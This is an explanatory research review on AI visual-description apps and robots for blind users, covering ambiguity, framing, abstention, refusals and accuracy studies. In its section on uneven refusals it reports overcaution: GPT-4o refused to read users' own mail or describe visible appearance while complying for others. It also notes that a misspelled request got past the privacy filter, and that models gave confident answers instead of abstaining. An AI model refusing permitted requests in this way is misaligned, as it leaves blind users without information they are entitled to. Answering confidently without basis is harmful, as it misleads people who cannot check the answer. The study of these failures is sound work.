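A model can detect an unclear pronoun from the wording of a request, but it needs the image to tell that "the mug" is ambiguous because there are two. A sighted person can usually see both mugs and will add "the blue one". A blind user may not know about the second mug, so she has no reason to be more specific. The model could tell her about it, but often misses the ambiguity.

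In *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2025) collected 5,500 questions and marked every part of the picture that each one could refer to. One question is "What is the cleaning product?" They point out that choosing the wrong product could lead a blind person to wash dishes with window cleaner. They also imagine someone asking "What is the medicine?" with three pill bottles in view.

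The team worked out why 265 of the questions were ambiguous. Of these, 74 came from VizWiz, where blind people had asked about their own photos. In 66 of the 74, the wording was vague ("What is this?") and the picture contained different kinds of object. Only three involved several objects of the same kind, compared with over 80% of the questions from people who could see the pictures. A likely reason is that blind people often point the camera at an object instead of naming it. "This" then means whatever the user aimed at, but it could also refer to anything else in the frame.

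Ambiguous questions are less common in practice than in this collection, because the team deliberately made nearly half of it ambiguous. They found only 165 ambiguous questions, just under 4%, among 4,440 from two existing collections, one of them VizWiz. A misunderstanding that involves pill bottles is still serious, even if it is rare.

At best, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly labelled 69.6% of the questions as ambiguous or clear. Labelling every question clear would have scored about 56%. Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQuA*, tested how two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded to ambiguity. For 900 of the questions, such as "What shape is this furniture?" in a room full of furniture, the sensible reply was to ask which object the user meant. Each model did so less than 1% of the time.

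Yet across all 3,600 test questions, 98.4% of GPT-5's answers were consistent with the photo. A user could therefore get a true statement about the wrong bottle, and someone checking the answer against the photo would find nothing wrong.

Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) found in *AmbiSteer* that three small open models still almost never asked for clarification unless instructed to. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to training that favours answering over asking. Developers can instead train a model to ask about the user's intent or predict it.

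### A description before the question

The most detailed record of blind people's own requests comes from *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a University of Maryland study of 11 blind people using Be My AI. Four were totally blind and seven were legally blind, a category that can include people with some remaining sight. Each person first did five tasks in a laboratory, including finding an exit door, checking a food label and locating a box of soup, which produced 55 conversations with the app. The participants then used it in daily life for ten days and submitted another 363 conversations, with notes on what they had been trying to do. Afterward, the researchers interviewed them about what they had wanted to hear.

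Be My AI did not let users send a question with the first photo, although the underlying model could have handled one. The app first described the photo in general terms and only then accepted questions, so even a user who knew exactly what she wanted had to begin with an underspecified request.

Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One woman, who was looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room, said the app "gave me a bunch of information that I did not want". Another wanted to ask how much protein a product contained before taking the picture, so that she wouldn't have to listen to the rest of the label. Still, about 10% of the diary conversations ended with the automatic description, and in nearly all of those the user had learned what she needed without asking a question.

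In the diary, users contributed a median of 10 words to a conversation and the app contributed 160. In the laboratory, the medians were 20 and 242. At 150 words a minute, 160 words take 64 seconds to hear, or about half a minute at double speed. These totals cover the whole conversation, but a user who wants one fact may have to listen to most of it first.

The right length for a description depended on the task. A woman searching for her TV remote wanted to hear only that it wasn't in the picture, so she could quickly photograph somewhere else. In the laboratory, participants liked detailed descriptions of unfamiliar places, which helped them build a mental map. Some suggested a "hurry mode" that would cut answers to the minimum. A lawyer checking his clothes before going out said that "no stain" would have been enough.

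The same lawyer wanted exact shades when he asked about the colour of his clothes, while another participant wanted only broad categories such as black or red. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues suggest this may be because he lost his sight later in life and she was blind from birth, but two people are too few to tell.

### Where "left" is

A correct answer can still misdirect a listener if she and the system use different frames of reference, meaning the things that positions are stated relative to. Be My AI usually gave positions within the picture, such as "top left of the image", which participants in a study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found hard to use. Some wanted positions relative to their body or hand, and others preferred a familiar landmark such as a laptop.

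The picture and the body disagree whenever the phone points somewhere other than straight ahead. Counting angles to the right as positive and angles to the left as negative,

direction from the user's front = direction the phone points + direction within the picture

Suppose the traveller is facing the reception desk but has turned her phone 40 degrees to the right. The lift appears 30 degrees to the left of the picture's centre, so it is 10 degrees (40 − 30) to her right. "On the left" describes the picture correctly but would turn her away from the lift. The model can't correct the direction from the photo alone, because the photo doesn't show which way she is facing.

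*InSight* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the problem by having users wear the phone on their chest, so that the camera and their body point the same way. The app gives clock directions, such as "bicycle in two meters at eleven o'clock", where 12 is straight ahead and each hour is 30 degrees. Most of the five visually impaired people who answered the team's questionnaire preferred these to left and right. This supports offering clock directions as an option, but five people are too few to show what most users would choose.

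Chairs and people have their own frames of reference because they have a front and a back. When a chair faces the traveller, the chair's right is on her left. As the *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) explains, "to the right of the chair" can therefore mean two different places. The robot model used in that report took the camera's point of view by default. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) gives the example of a bag that is to the left of a man in the picture but on the right from his own point of view. Descriptions often don't specify the frame of reference, and according to *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026), models then tend to answer inconsistently.

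This kind of failure is hard for sighted people to detect. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of descriptions for blind and low-vision people who make 3D models, reports that the information is present and correct, but the listener has trouble fitting it into her own mental picture. No single way of describing positions worked for everyone in the study.

A human helper can agree on a frame with a blind person before giving directions. In *(Computer) Vision in Action*, Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026) filmed a blind woman, Laura, looking for a stain on a blanket. She started with ChatGPT's voice mode, which had access to her phone's camera. She showed it one area after another, but it didn't find the stain and never suggested how to get a better view.

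Laura then called a Be My Eyes volunteer, who asked her to touch the camera and then put her hand on the bed directly beneath it. When the volunteer told her to move her hand to the right, both were working from the same starting point, and Laura soon touched the stain.

This is one comparison with one person. Laura had also moved clothes out of the way during the ChatGPT attempt, which may have made the volunteer's job easier. Because ChatGPT never detected the stain, a shared starting point alone wouldn't have made that attempt succeed. But the method is easy to use elsewhere. A participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study told Be My AI that her next photo would show her touching a bottle, and asked whether she should then move left, right, up or down.

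### What people asked and how often it worked

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues sorted the questions in the diary conversations by type:

| Type of question | Share of diary conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 40.38% | "What color are the pillows on the couch?" |
| Reading text | 20.33% | "What is written on the door?" |
| Location | 9.62% | "Where is the ID card?" |
| Identification | 8.79% | "What is in the boxes?" |
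| Unanswerable to the end | 5.49% | (the photos lacked the information) |

The description category includes "Is anyone sitting on the bench?", which resembles the traveller's question about a free chair. The woman who wanted to know whether a park bench was empty needed a yes or no and had little use for a description. Categories like these group questions by topic, which may not help much in deciding how to answer them.

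Identification questions made up 44% of the 495 questions in an older VizWiz sample, compared with 8.79% of the Be My AI questions. The researchers think the share is lower because Be My AI's first description usually names the object before the user can ask. The older scheme had no separate category for location questions. People now ask them even though Be My AI is not a mobility aid, according to its terms of service.

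The team also divided the 363 diary conversations into three groups based on the number of rounds and whether the user reported success. They used k-means clustering, which puts each item in the group whose average is closest to it.

The largest group contained 286 short conversations that succeeded, with a median of two rounds. In one, a woman photographed the view from an aeroplane window, heard what was outside and thanked the app. Another 53 conversations failed after a median of three rounds. These came from only five participants, who often gave up early. One woman took three photos of a razor's box without capturing the instructions, then stopped. The remaining 24 had mixed results and were longer, with a median of 10.5 rounds and a maximum of 21. One was a successful ten-round search for ranch dressing in a fridge.

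Reported success was one of the method's two inputs, so a successful group and an unsuccessful one were to be expected. The group sizes are more informative. Almost 79% of the conversations were short and successful, and only about 7% turned into long struggles.

The failures had three main causes. Often the photo didn't show the necessary information or the app couldn't read it, especially when text curved round a bottle. Some requests were beyond the system, such as working out a sofa's dimensions from a photo. In other cases the model made a mistake, such as giving a bag of salad an expiry date of February 2024, which the user knew couldn't be right. When information was missing or unreadable, sending more photos solved the problem 66% of the time.

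Misunderstanding the request is not among these causes. In this study, it seems mainly to have made users listen longer and ask more questions, which a success rate doesn't measure.

The success rate also depends on users' own reports, and a few users accepted wrong answers, mostly about complicated layouts they couldn't easily check, such as microwave control panels and washing machine knobs. Participants were more careful when they thought the stakes were high. Several preferred a sighted person's help with medication, and one described checking with her cane whether the app was right about an exit door. The true success rate is therefore probably somewhat lower than the reported one, but the study can't show by how much.

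### How users steered the answers

In the laboratory, the researchers taught participants several ways to influence Be My AI's answers. These methods could affect only the current conversation, because the app didn't remember preferences afterwards. Participants usually just asked questions, and on average about 75% of each participant's diary conversations contained at least one. One man said that asking was "just more natural", and a woman compared it to googling.

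The table gives the number of participants who used each technique, except where it states otherwise.

| Technique | Example | Laboratory | Diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the answer | "Helpful" | 10 | 6, to a limited extent |
| Asking for more or less detail | "Less details" | 6 | 6 |
| Stating a purpose | "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?" | 9 | At least 3 |
| Giving a reason | Asking about cups near the soup to avoid a spill | 5 | Rare, apart from one man |
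| Splitting the task | Asking which shelf, then where on the shelf | 3 | 9 |
| Describing the object | "The sanitizer has the blue cap" | 10 | 6.61% of conversations |

Splitting a task into smaller questions gained the most users outside the laboratory. One woman looking for a box of food asked which shelf it was on, where it was from left to right and whether anything was in front of it. Each question has fewer possible meanings than "Where is the box?", and she didn't need to know what the box looked like. Another participant found the method slow but called it "the only way" to be sure an answer was completely correct.

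Describing the object was popular in the laboratory but rare in the diary, probably because users often didn't know what it looked like. One woman wasn't sure how to describe her own keychain.

Two people who had been sceptical about telling the app their purpose went on to do so repeatedly and named it as a favourite technique. One was trying to cut down on salt and had seen no reason to tell the app, since she could just ask how much sodium a product contained. The other was the lawyer, who had doubted that the system could work out what he wanted. He found that the app still applied his purpose when he added photos to the same conversation, so he didn't have to repeat it. Others continued to ask a narrower question instead of stating their purpose. One woman who was deciding whether to wear high heels to a concert asked only whether it was wet outside.

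Asking for less detail also continued outside the laboratory. One participant regularly told the app to describe a single thing "and nothing else around it". Another had liked this technique in the laboratory and had long thought that Be My AI talked too much, but she never recorded using it in her diary.

The one-word ratings had no direct effect on the answers, but they are useful evidence about the participants. Eight people gave positive ratings, although some of them hadn't found the description helpful enough. One woman replied "helpful" even though she hadn't managed to find the door from the app's answers alone. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues suggest that participants may have wanted to be positive about the technology. If so, this could also have raised the reported success rate.

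Some users also told the app that they were blind. One explained that she needed to know what was around an object because she couldn't see how the photo framed it. The app then described the nearby objects and their positions relative to the one she wanted. This response is hard to attribute to the mention of blindness, though, because she had asked for exactly that information in the same sentence.

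Some participants challenged answers that seemed wrong. The app told one man that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90. He asked whether the price was really $69.99, and the app corrected itself. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had read the label again or merely agreed with him.

Participants used steering techniques in 46% of the conversations they had in a hurry and 54% of the others. The difference is small, but it suggests people may steer less when they have the least time for a long answer. Both figures are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers had asked everyone to experiment.

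## What the picture can and cannot answer

Suppose the traveller takes a carton of milk out of a fridge, photographs it and asks when it expires. The photo may not show the date. Her hand may have moved and blurred it, or the kitchen may be dark because she had no reason to switch on the light. The date may be on the side facing away from the camera, or on the top of the carton, just outside the frame. Rewording the question won't help, because the app answers every follow-up from the same photo.

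A question is answerable if the picture contains enough evidence to answer it. The same photo may be good enough to answer "Is this milk?" but not "What is the expiry date?" A sighted person would see the problem on the screen and take another photo before asking, while a blind user learns of it only if the app reports it.

### Photos taken without sight

The best-known figures on how often this happens come from VizWiz, an app that sent blind people's photos and spoken questions to human workers. Its users asked 72,205 questions over four years and agreed to share 48,169 of them. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, turned these into a public dataset of 31,173 questions, each with its photo. Workers transcribed the recordings to hide users' voices, and reviewers removed anything that might identify someone, such as faces, addressed letters and prescriptions.

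Ten crowd workers answered each question. They could reply "Unsuitable Image" if the photo was too poor, or "Unanswerable" if it didn't contain the answer. The team counted a question as unanswerable when at least half the workers gave one of these replies. By this measure, 28.63% of the questions, or about 8,900, were unanswerable. They included questions about who a letter was for and what temperature an oven was at.

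That share may be different for today's apps. The photos date from 2011 onwards, and phone cameras have improved since. But the reviewers removed 578 poor photos and 725 cluttered scenes in case they contained something private, so users probably sent more bad photos than the dataset suggests.

Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, asked five workers to look for flaws in each of 39,181 photos from the same app. They counted a flaw if at least two of the five workers noticed it.

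| Flaw | Share of photos |
|---|---|
| Part of something necessary is outside the frame | 55.6% |
| Blur | 41.0% |
| Picture needs rotating | 17.5% |
| Too dark | 5.6% |
| Too bright | 5.3% |
| A finger or other object is in the way | 3.6% |

Many photos had several flaws, so the shares add up to more than 100%. A flaw also counted if it got only two votes out of five, and some photos got two votes for bad framing and two for having no flaws. This explains how 55.6% of photos could count as badly framed when the team puts the share of flawed photos at 51.6%.

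The workers could not recognise 14.8% of the photos. Bad light was much rarer than bad framing but more likely to make a photo unrecognisable. Just over 40% of the photos that were too dark or too bright were unrecognisable, compared with 8.3% of those that needed rotating, since viewers can tilt their heads.

*Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), a more recent diary study, rated 92% of 316 photos as clear but 64% as poorly lit. It counted uneven light and shadows as poor lighting, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that lighting has got worse since VizWiz.

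### Photos that people can read and models can't

A model can also miss an answer that is in the photo. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *It's trained by non-disabled people* with 1,859 VizWiz photos of household products, all of which sighted people could identify. A caption counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right, because "beans" is little use to someone who wants kidney beans.

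GPT-4.1, the best of the four models, identified 98.5% of the products in the 729 good photos and 74.9% of those in the 1,130 flawed ones. It scored 89.1% when the only flaw was rotation, 83.6% when it was framing, 78.3% when it was blur, and 63.6% when a photo had all three. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by a similar amount, from 95.7% on good photos to 71.7% on flawed ones. Newer models may do better on flawed photos, but a high score on clear photos is poor evidence that they do.

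Models can guess some of what a photo leaves out. When a photo cut off part of a detergent's name, leaving "Tid" and "DS", GPT-4.1 and Gemini both worked out that it was Tide Pods. Such guesses are useful for a famous brand but risky when two products look alike. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, and one respondent whose husband is very allergic to peaches said that an app had identified tinned pears as peaches.

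GPT-4.1 identified 98.8% of the products with rounded labels in good photos, so curved labels did not seem to be a problem. But a product's name is usually in large type on the front. Survey participants still had trouble with the instructions on the back of a bottle, which are in smaller type and wrap out of view.

### A phone in the hand and a camera on a robot

A robot's camera avoids some of these flaws. It sits at a known height and angle, so its pictures are level and nobody's finger covers the lens. If an object is outside the frame, the robot can turn towards it. But a guide robot can't pick up the milk to look at the other side. WanderGuide's original cameras were lower than most tables, so a tabletop would have hidden much of what was lying on it.

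Distance also matters. If a camera takes pictures *P* pixels wide and its view spans an angle *θ*, an object of width *w* at distance *D* covers about

*P* × *w* / (2 × *D* × tan(*θ*/2)) pixels.

A robot camera with WanderGuide's original resolution of 640 pixels and a 90-degree view would record a door sign 20 centimetres wide and three metres away as 21 pixels wide. If the sign had eight letters, each would be less than three pixels wide, too narrow to read. A phone that takes pictures 4,032 pixels wide with a 65-degree view, held 30 centimetres from the sign, would record it as about 2,100 pixels wide. The letters would still be large after the software shrinks the photo.

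The phone does much better here, but only because its user has already found the sign. A blind person in the middle of a corridor may not know there is a sign, while a robot with a wide view may detect it and drive closer. Nobody seems to have tested a phone and a robot with the same questions in the same building, so it isn't clear which would more often take a picture that contains the answer.

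### The cost of abstaining

When the picture doesn't contain the answer, the best reply is an abstention, such as "I can't see a date." Two figures describe how well an app handles this:

- coverage = questions answered / questions asked
- error rate = wrong answers / questions answered

Imagine that users ask an app 100 questions, 70 of them answerable. If it answers everything, it gets 60 right. The other 40 answers are wrong, including all 30 to the unanswerable questions. The developer then makes the app more cautious in two steps:

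| Setting | Answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100% | 40% |
| Cautious | 70 | 54 | 16 | 70% | 23% |
| Very cautious | 42 | 38 | 4 | 42% | 10% |

Moving to the cautious setting prevents 24 wrong answers and withholds 6 right ones, which most users would probably accept. Moving from there to the very cautious setting prevents another 12 wrong answers but withholds 16 right ones. The error rate falls again, but a user who hears "I can't tell" for more than half of her questions may stop using the app.

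How cautious the app should be depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a wrong one costs *c* points and an abstention is worth nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it is worthwhile on average when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c* > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

For the colour of a cushion, *c* might be 1, and the app should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. For the name of a medicine, *c* might be 19 or more, and the app should answer only if it is at least 95% sure. A single confidence threshold will therefore be too strict for questions like the first or too lax for questions like the second.

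### How often models abstain

All of this assumes that an app can detect which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to answer when they should. The researchers first surveyed 106 people about how they used AI and where it failed them. They based five tests on the replies, covering picture descriptions that depend on cultural knowledge, questions in many languages, braille in photos, everyday and assistive objects, and short videos.

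Some test questions came with a picture or video that didn't contain enough information for a reliable answer. Hildebrandt's later news article *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (2026) reports that the models often answered without signalling uncertainty. The article gives the number of models as 13, but Karamolegkou and colleagues tested 12. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that the hardest questions get "the most confident answers", even when the material is insufficient. The tests did not cover live navigation, where a user has less time to doubt an answer.

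The problem has persisted since the 2025 models. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) used an AI model to help write questions about ordinary photographs, then removed any whose wording gave away whether they were answerable. Half of the remaining questions were unanswerable. Three closed models, which can't be downloaded, declined to answer an average of only 16.3% of the unanswerable ones.

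He and Chen then asked the same models to say, yes or no, whether each question could be answered from the picture. The models now identified 94.9% of the unanswerable questions, but they accepted only 68.4% of the answerable ones, compared with the 98.0% they had answered before.

Applying these rates to VizWiz's mix of roughly 71 answerable and 29 unanswerable questions in every 100 gives a sense of the trade-off:

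- Without the yes-or-no check, the models would answer about 94 questions, and 24 of those answers would have no basis in the photo.
- With the check, they would answer about 50 questions, and only one or two answers would have no basis. They would also withhold answers to 21 more of the answerable questions.

This estimate is rough because He and Chen's photos weren't taken by blind people, and it doesn't count wrong answers to answerable questions. Still, adding the check to an app would nearly halve its coverage. That might be acceptable for reading a medicine label, but it would frustrate someone sorting laundry.

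A better solution would be to make the models' judgement more accurate, and there is some evidence that the necessary information is already inside them. A model turns each question and picture into a long list of numbers, *h*, just before it starts its answer. He and Chen averaged these lists separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. With *d* as the direction from the unanswerable average to the answerable one, *c* as the midpoint between them and *σ* as a scaling factor, they gave each question a score:

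*z* = (*h* − *c*) · *d* / *σ*

A positive score means the question looks answerable. In one small open model, a random answerable question scored higher than a random unanswerable one about 90% of the time, even when the model was about to answer both. He and Chen suggest that training rewards models for producing answers, so the information in the score has little effect on what they write.

They then trained the model to start each response by choosing "answerable" or "unanswerable". After this training, it chose correctly whether to answer or abstain 86.33% of the time, up from 56.67%. Answering every question would have scored 50%.

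*Lost in Contrast* (October 2026) changes how the software picks words instead of retraining the model. Of 949 VizWiz questions that an older open model should have declined to answer, it declined 66 with the new method and 33 with the old one. The number of correct answers in the full test stayed at 852. But even with the new method, the model still answered 883 of the 949 questions.

Guide robots have another reason to decline to answer, because a user may ask about somewhere the robot hasn't been. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone asks whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has never entered the bathroom but replies that the floor is dry.

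Wu and colleagues showed models videos of homes and asked 1,636 questions that called for abstention, including some that were merely ambiguous. People abstained on 91.17% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 42.79% and GPT-5 on 22.19%. Gemini abstained on 86.30% of questions when the video lacked the information, but on only 39.71% when the question rested on a false assumption, such as asking what the teddy bear on the bed is made of when there is no teddy bear. A blind user could easily ask such a question if the first description mentioned an object that wasn't there.

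Questions about position are also difficult when one object hides another. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions, including some that were unanswerable. No model both declined to answer more than 55% of the unanswerable questions and was right more than 55% of the times it declined.

### Help with aiming the camera

An app that answers "I can't see a date" is more useful if it adds an instruction such as "Turn the carton to the left." The Be My AI diaries showed that another photo often solves the problem, but someone who can't see the first one may not know what to change. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) reports that nine of its 12 participants found framing difficult. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 63% of participants usually needed two or three photos, and nearly half spent two to four minutes getting the information they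 wanted.

Early vision-language models gave poor advice on retaking photos. *VIAssist* (2024) asked GPT-4V how to retake a photo that had missed the text on a street sign. The model's tips included checking that the text was legible in the new photo, which a blind user can't do.

*Right this way* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can tell a user how to move the camera, using 821 VizWiz photos and questions. For each one, a model had to choose whether to move the camera left, right, up or down, leave it where it was, or conclude that moving it wouldn't help. GPT-4o chose correctly for 60% of all the photos but only 19% of the 291 where moving the camera could help, compared with about 17% for random guessing among the six options. GPT-4o also confused opposite directions, which would lead the user to move the camera further from what she wanted to capture.

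The team improved smaller models by training them on automatically generated examples. To make these, they took a photo that a model could answer a question about and cropped one side. If the model then got the answer wrong, the correct advice was to move the camera towards the missing side. The best result on the 291 photos rose to 52%, so nearly half of the advice was still wrong. The test also allowed only one direction at a time and no distances, whereas a real user may need to move the camera a few centimetres up and to the left.

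Live guidance can correct its own mistakes because the camera keeps sending new pictures. A typical system detects the object and calculates how far it is from the centre:

offset = (object's position − centre of picture) / half the picture's width

The offset is −1 at the left edge, 0 in the middle and +1 at the right edge. An app can turn it into words such as "move left" or into beeps that speed up as the offset approaches zero. Beeps can change several times a second, while a spoken instruction takes about a second and may be out of date by the time it ends. Words are better for explaining a problem, such as a dark room. Neither can guide the user to an object that is out of view until she sweeps the camera and part of it appears.

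Seeing AI uses beeps to help users find a barcode. Of the 41 people in Garg and colleagues' survey who commented on them, 14 had positive experiences and 27 had negative or mixed ones. One called it "a game of hot and cold". Some found it hard to hold the phone steady, and others didn't know which side of the packet the barcode was on.

Be My AI gives feedback on the photo after the user has taken it. This feedback got 26 positive comments and 21 negative or mixed ones. A participant who wanted more than a warning about quality wrote that "you have to tell someone how to fix it". Only six of the 86 participants felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo wasn't good enough.

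These are opinions about two apps from early 2025. A controlled trial would need to compare photos taken by the same people with and without guidance. Google's Guided Vision now offers the live guidance several participants asked for, but its launch figures don't show how often users get the right object into the frame.

### Refusals to describe people

An app may also withhold information that is visible in the photo. If the traveller photographs the two people behind a hotel desk, a model may be able to describe their faces, but its provider may have trained it to refuse. Refusing lowers the share of questions the app answers and may not prevent an error, because the description might have been correct.

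In July 2023, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that Be My AI had stopped describing faces and was telling its blind testers it had obscured the faces for privacy reasons. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

OpenAI explained its policy on describing people that September in a safety report on GPT-4V. It had trained the model to refuse to identify people from photos, and in internal tests the model refused more than 98% of the time. But testers had argued strongly for descriptions of the people they met, their relatives and themselves, so OpenAI planned to let Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone.

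Microsoft had made a similar exception a year earlier. It withdrew general access to software that estimated age, gender and emotion from faces, but let Seeing AI keep using it. The app also lets users save photos of people they know so it can name them later.

The privacy case for refusing is strongest for requests to name strangers. An app that could identify anyone by their face would help a blind person greet a colleague, but also help a stalker identify a woman on a train. The provider usually can't tell which of them is asking, and the woman hasn't agreed to be identified. The law can also deter providers. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting measurements of their faces. Guesses about someone's ethnicity or mood carry a different risk, because they may be wrong or reflect biases in the training data.

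Blind users have the strongest case for being told what anyone in the room can see, such as whether a receptionist has a beard or is smiling. Withholding these details gives the receptionist almost no extra privacy and leaves the blind guest knowing less than everyone else in the lobby. A rule that lets the robot or app describe visible features but name only people the user has saved would meet most of both sides' concerns, although a saved friend may not have agreed to be identified.

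To protect privacy, Gurari and colleagues removed from VizWiz any photo that showed part of a face, so the dataset provides very little evidence of how well models answer blind people's questions about other people.

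## How accurate first descriptions and follow-up answers are

An app can answer a question wrongly even when the photo shows the answer. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened to 20 people in daily life. Their app's first descriptions rarely contained anything false, but it answered only 57% of follow-up questions correctly.

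In a survey for the American Foundation for the Blind's *Innovation for Access* (2026), 79% of the blind and low-vision participants used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud.

### Two weeks with VisionPal

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built an app, VisionPal, because companies don't give researchers access to records of what users ask. It worked much like Seeing AI. Users took a photo, heard a description, could ask questions about it, and then filled in a short survey. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and answers. With each question, the app sent the model the photo and the whole conversation so far.

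Thirteen participants were blind and seven had low vision. They were 19 to 75 years old, nearly all lived in the United States, and all had used similar apps before. Each used VisionPal for two weeks between October and December 2024. Together they made 551 diary entries, ranging from 5 to 62 per person.

About two thirds of the app's use was in homes, after adjusting for how much each person used it. Only about 2.5% was for finding a way through a space. The results are therefore much better evidence about descriptions of household items, such as food packets and clothes, than about descriptions of places such as hotel lobbies.

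The team instructed the model to keep its first description to one sentence and to leave out anything obvious to a blind person. They wanted short descriptions so that participants would have a reason to ask questions. Participants asked questions in 375 entries, or 68%. In the rest, they often needed only a quick overview or didn't want to dictate questions in public. One professional Paralympic athlete wrote that getting everything she needed from VisionPal felt "like pulling teeth". She asked questions in only six of her 26 entries because other apps gave her more information with less prompting.

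The researchers compared each first description with its photo and counted the hallucinations. A description got 3 points if it had none, 2 if it had one and 1 if it had more. Of the 550 descriptions, 505 (91.8%) got 3 points, 41 got 2 and 4 got 1, for an average of 2.91. One of the worst described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.

### What happened when users asked questions

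Participants asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged that 549 could be answered from the photo. The table shows the results for those 549. Its last column excludes questions that got no answer.

| Result | Questions | Share of all 549 | Share of the 468 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% | 66.5% |
| Partly correct: incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Partly incorrect: some true, some false | 43 | 7.8% | 9.2% |
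| Incorrect | 79 | 14.4% | 16.9% |
| No answer | 81 | 14.8% | – |

The 81 unanswered questions include 59 abstentions, 18 technical failures and four cases where the app talked about something else.

In all, 122 answers contained something false. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report this as 22.2% of the questions, but it is 26.1% of the answers, which is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to believe an answer. If errors are independent, the chance that three answers contain nothing false is about 40% (0.739³).

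Neither figure includes the 77 questions that the photos couldn't answer. If the app abstained on all of those, the share of false answers is still 26.1%. If it invented an answer to every one, the share rises to 36.5% (199 of 545). The true share is probably in between, because the researchers noticed that the app tended to answer confidently instead of abstaining when text was unreadable.

### Reading text was the weakest point

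Accuracy depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Number | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and graphics | 156 | "Tell me the text of the signs." | 41% correct or partly correct |
| Identification | 121 | "What kind of keyboard is it?" | 57.9% correct |
| Verification | 104 | "Is there orange juice?" | 68.3% correct |
| Visual features | 86 | "What color is the shirt?" | 77.1% correct |
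| Location | 21 | "In which position is root beer?" | About a third wrong or partly wrong |

The remaining 61 questions asked for a general description.

The app answered 118 of the text questions, and 54 of those answers (46%) contained something false, compared with 68 of 350 answers (19%) to all other questions. The errors about text were also hard to notice. They included a dose of 100 milligrams instead of 200, a wrong cooking time and a wrong address. Calling a medicine box a shoe would do less harm because the user could feel the mistake.

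The location result is much less certain because it comes from only 21 questions. Seven of the answers were wrong, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 55%. The result fits the participants' ratings, since they were dissatisfied with 20% of the entries in which they wanted to locate something.

Some mistakes had immediate consequences. The app gave one man the wrong seat number on a plane, which caused confusion during boarding. When another man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, the app told him there was none, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould.

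### Uneven refusals

Of the 59 abstentions, 28 were on requests to read text, mostly because the model treated the text as private. Another 15 were on requests to identify a person or object.

The model's refusals were inconsistent. It refused to read details from one participant's envelope but read another's letter in full, including information about his salary. It refused several times to tell one woman about gender or eye colour, while two others got descriptions of their own appearance without difficulty. One man's request to describe somebody came out as "Discord a man there", and the misspelling seems to have got it past the filter.

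VisionPal's instructions didn't mention privacy, so these refusals must have come from GPT-4o or OpenAI's service. Refusals that depend on spelling give the people in the photo very little protection. They also make the app harder to rely on, because a blind person can't predict whether it will read her own mail to her. If it refuses, she may have to show a private letter to a sighted person.

### High ratings despite the errors

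Participants rated VisionPal an average of 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust. They rated satisfaction 1 or 2 in only about 7% of the 446 completed surveys, and trust that low in about 6%.

These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. Users gave them soon after hearing the answers, and those who didn't know about an error had no reason to give a lower rating. Low ratings tended to come from people who had discovered an error, such as the man with the wrong seat number. Each rating also covered a whole entry, so it can't show whether someone trusted the description more than the answers.

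People may also find wrong answers more convincing when they are long. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Mina Huh and colleagues in which 20 blind and low-vision people judged answers from six models. The participants tended to find long answers plausible whether or not the answers were correct.

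VisionPal still did much better than the app in the team's earlier diary study, *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*. That app used a Microsoft captioning model and didn't let users ask questions. Its 16 users gave it 2.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 2.43 out of 4 for trust. VisionPal's trust rating would be 3.07 on the same four-point scale.

The researchers gave the older captions an average accuracy of 1.95 out of 3, compared with VisionPal's 2.91, but the scores aren't comparable. The older captions had to match what a sighted person would see, while VisionPal's only had to avoid false statements, so a vague caption such as "a room with furniture" could get full marks.

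Omissions matter because users draw conclusions from them. One woman in the earlier study wanted to enter a chapel only if nobody was there. The caption didn't mention any people, so she concluded it was empty. A caption that left out a person in the back row would still get 3 points under the newer scoring.

### How much of the gap is real

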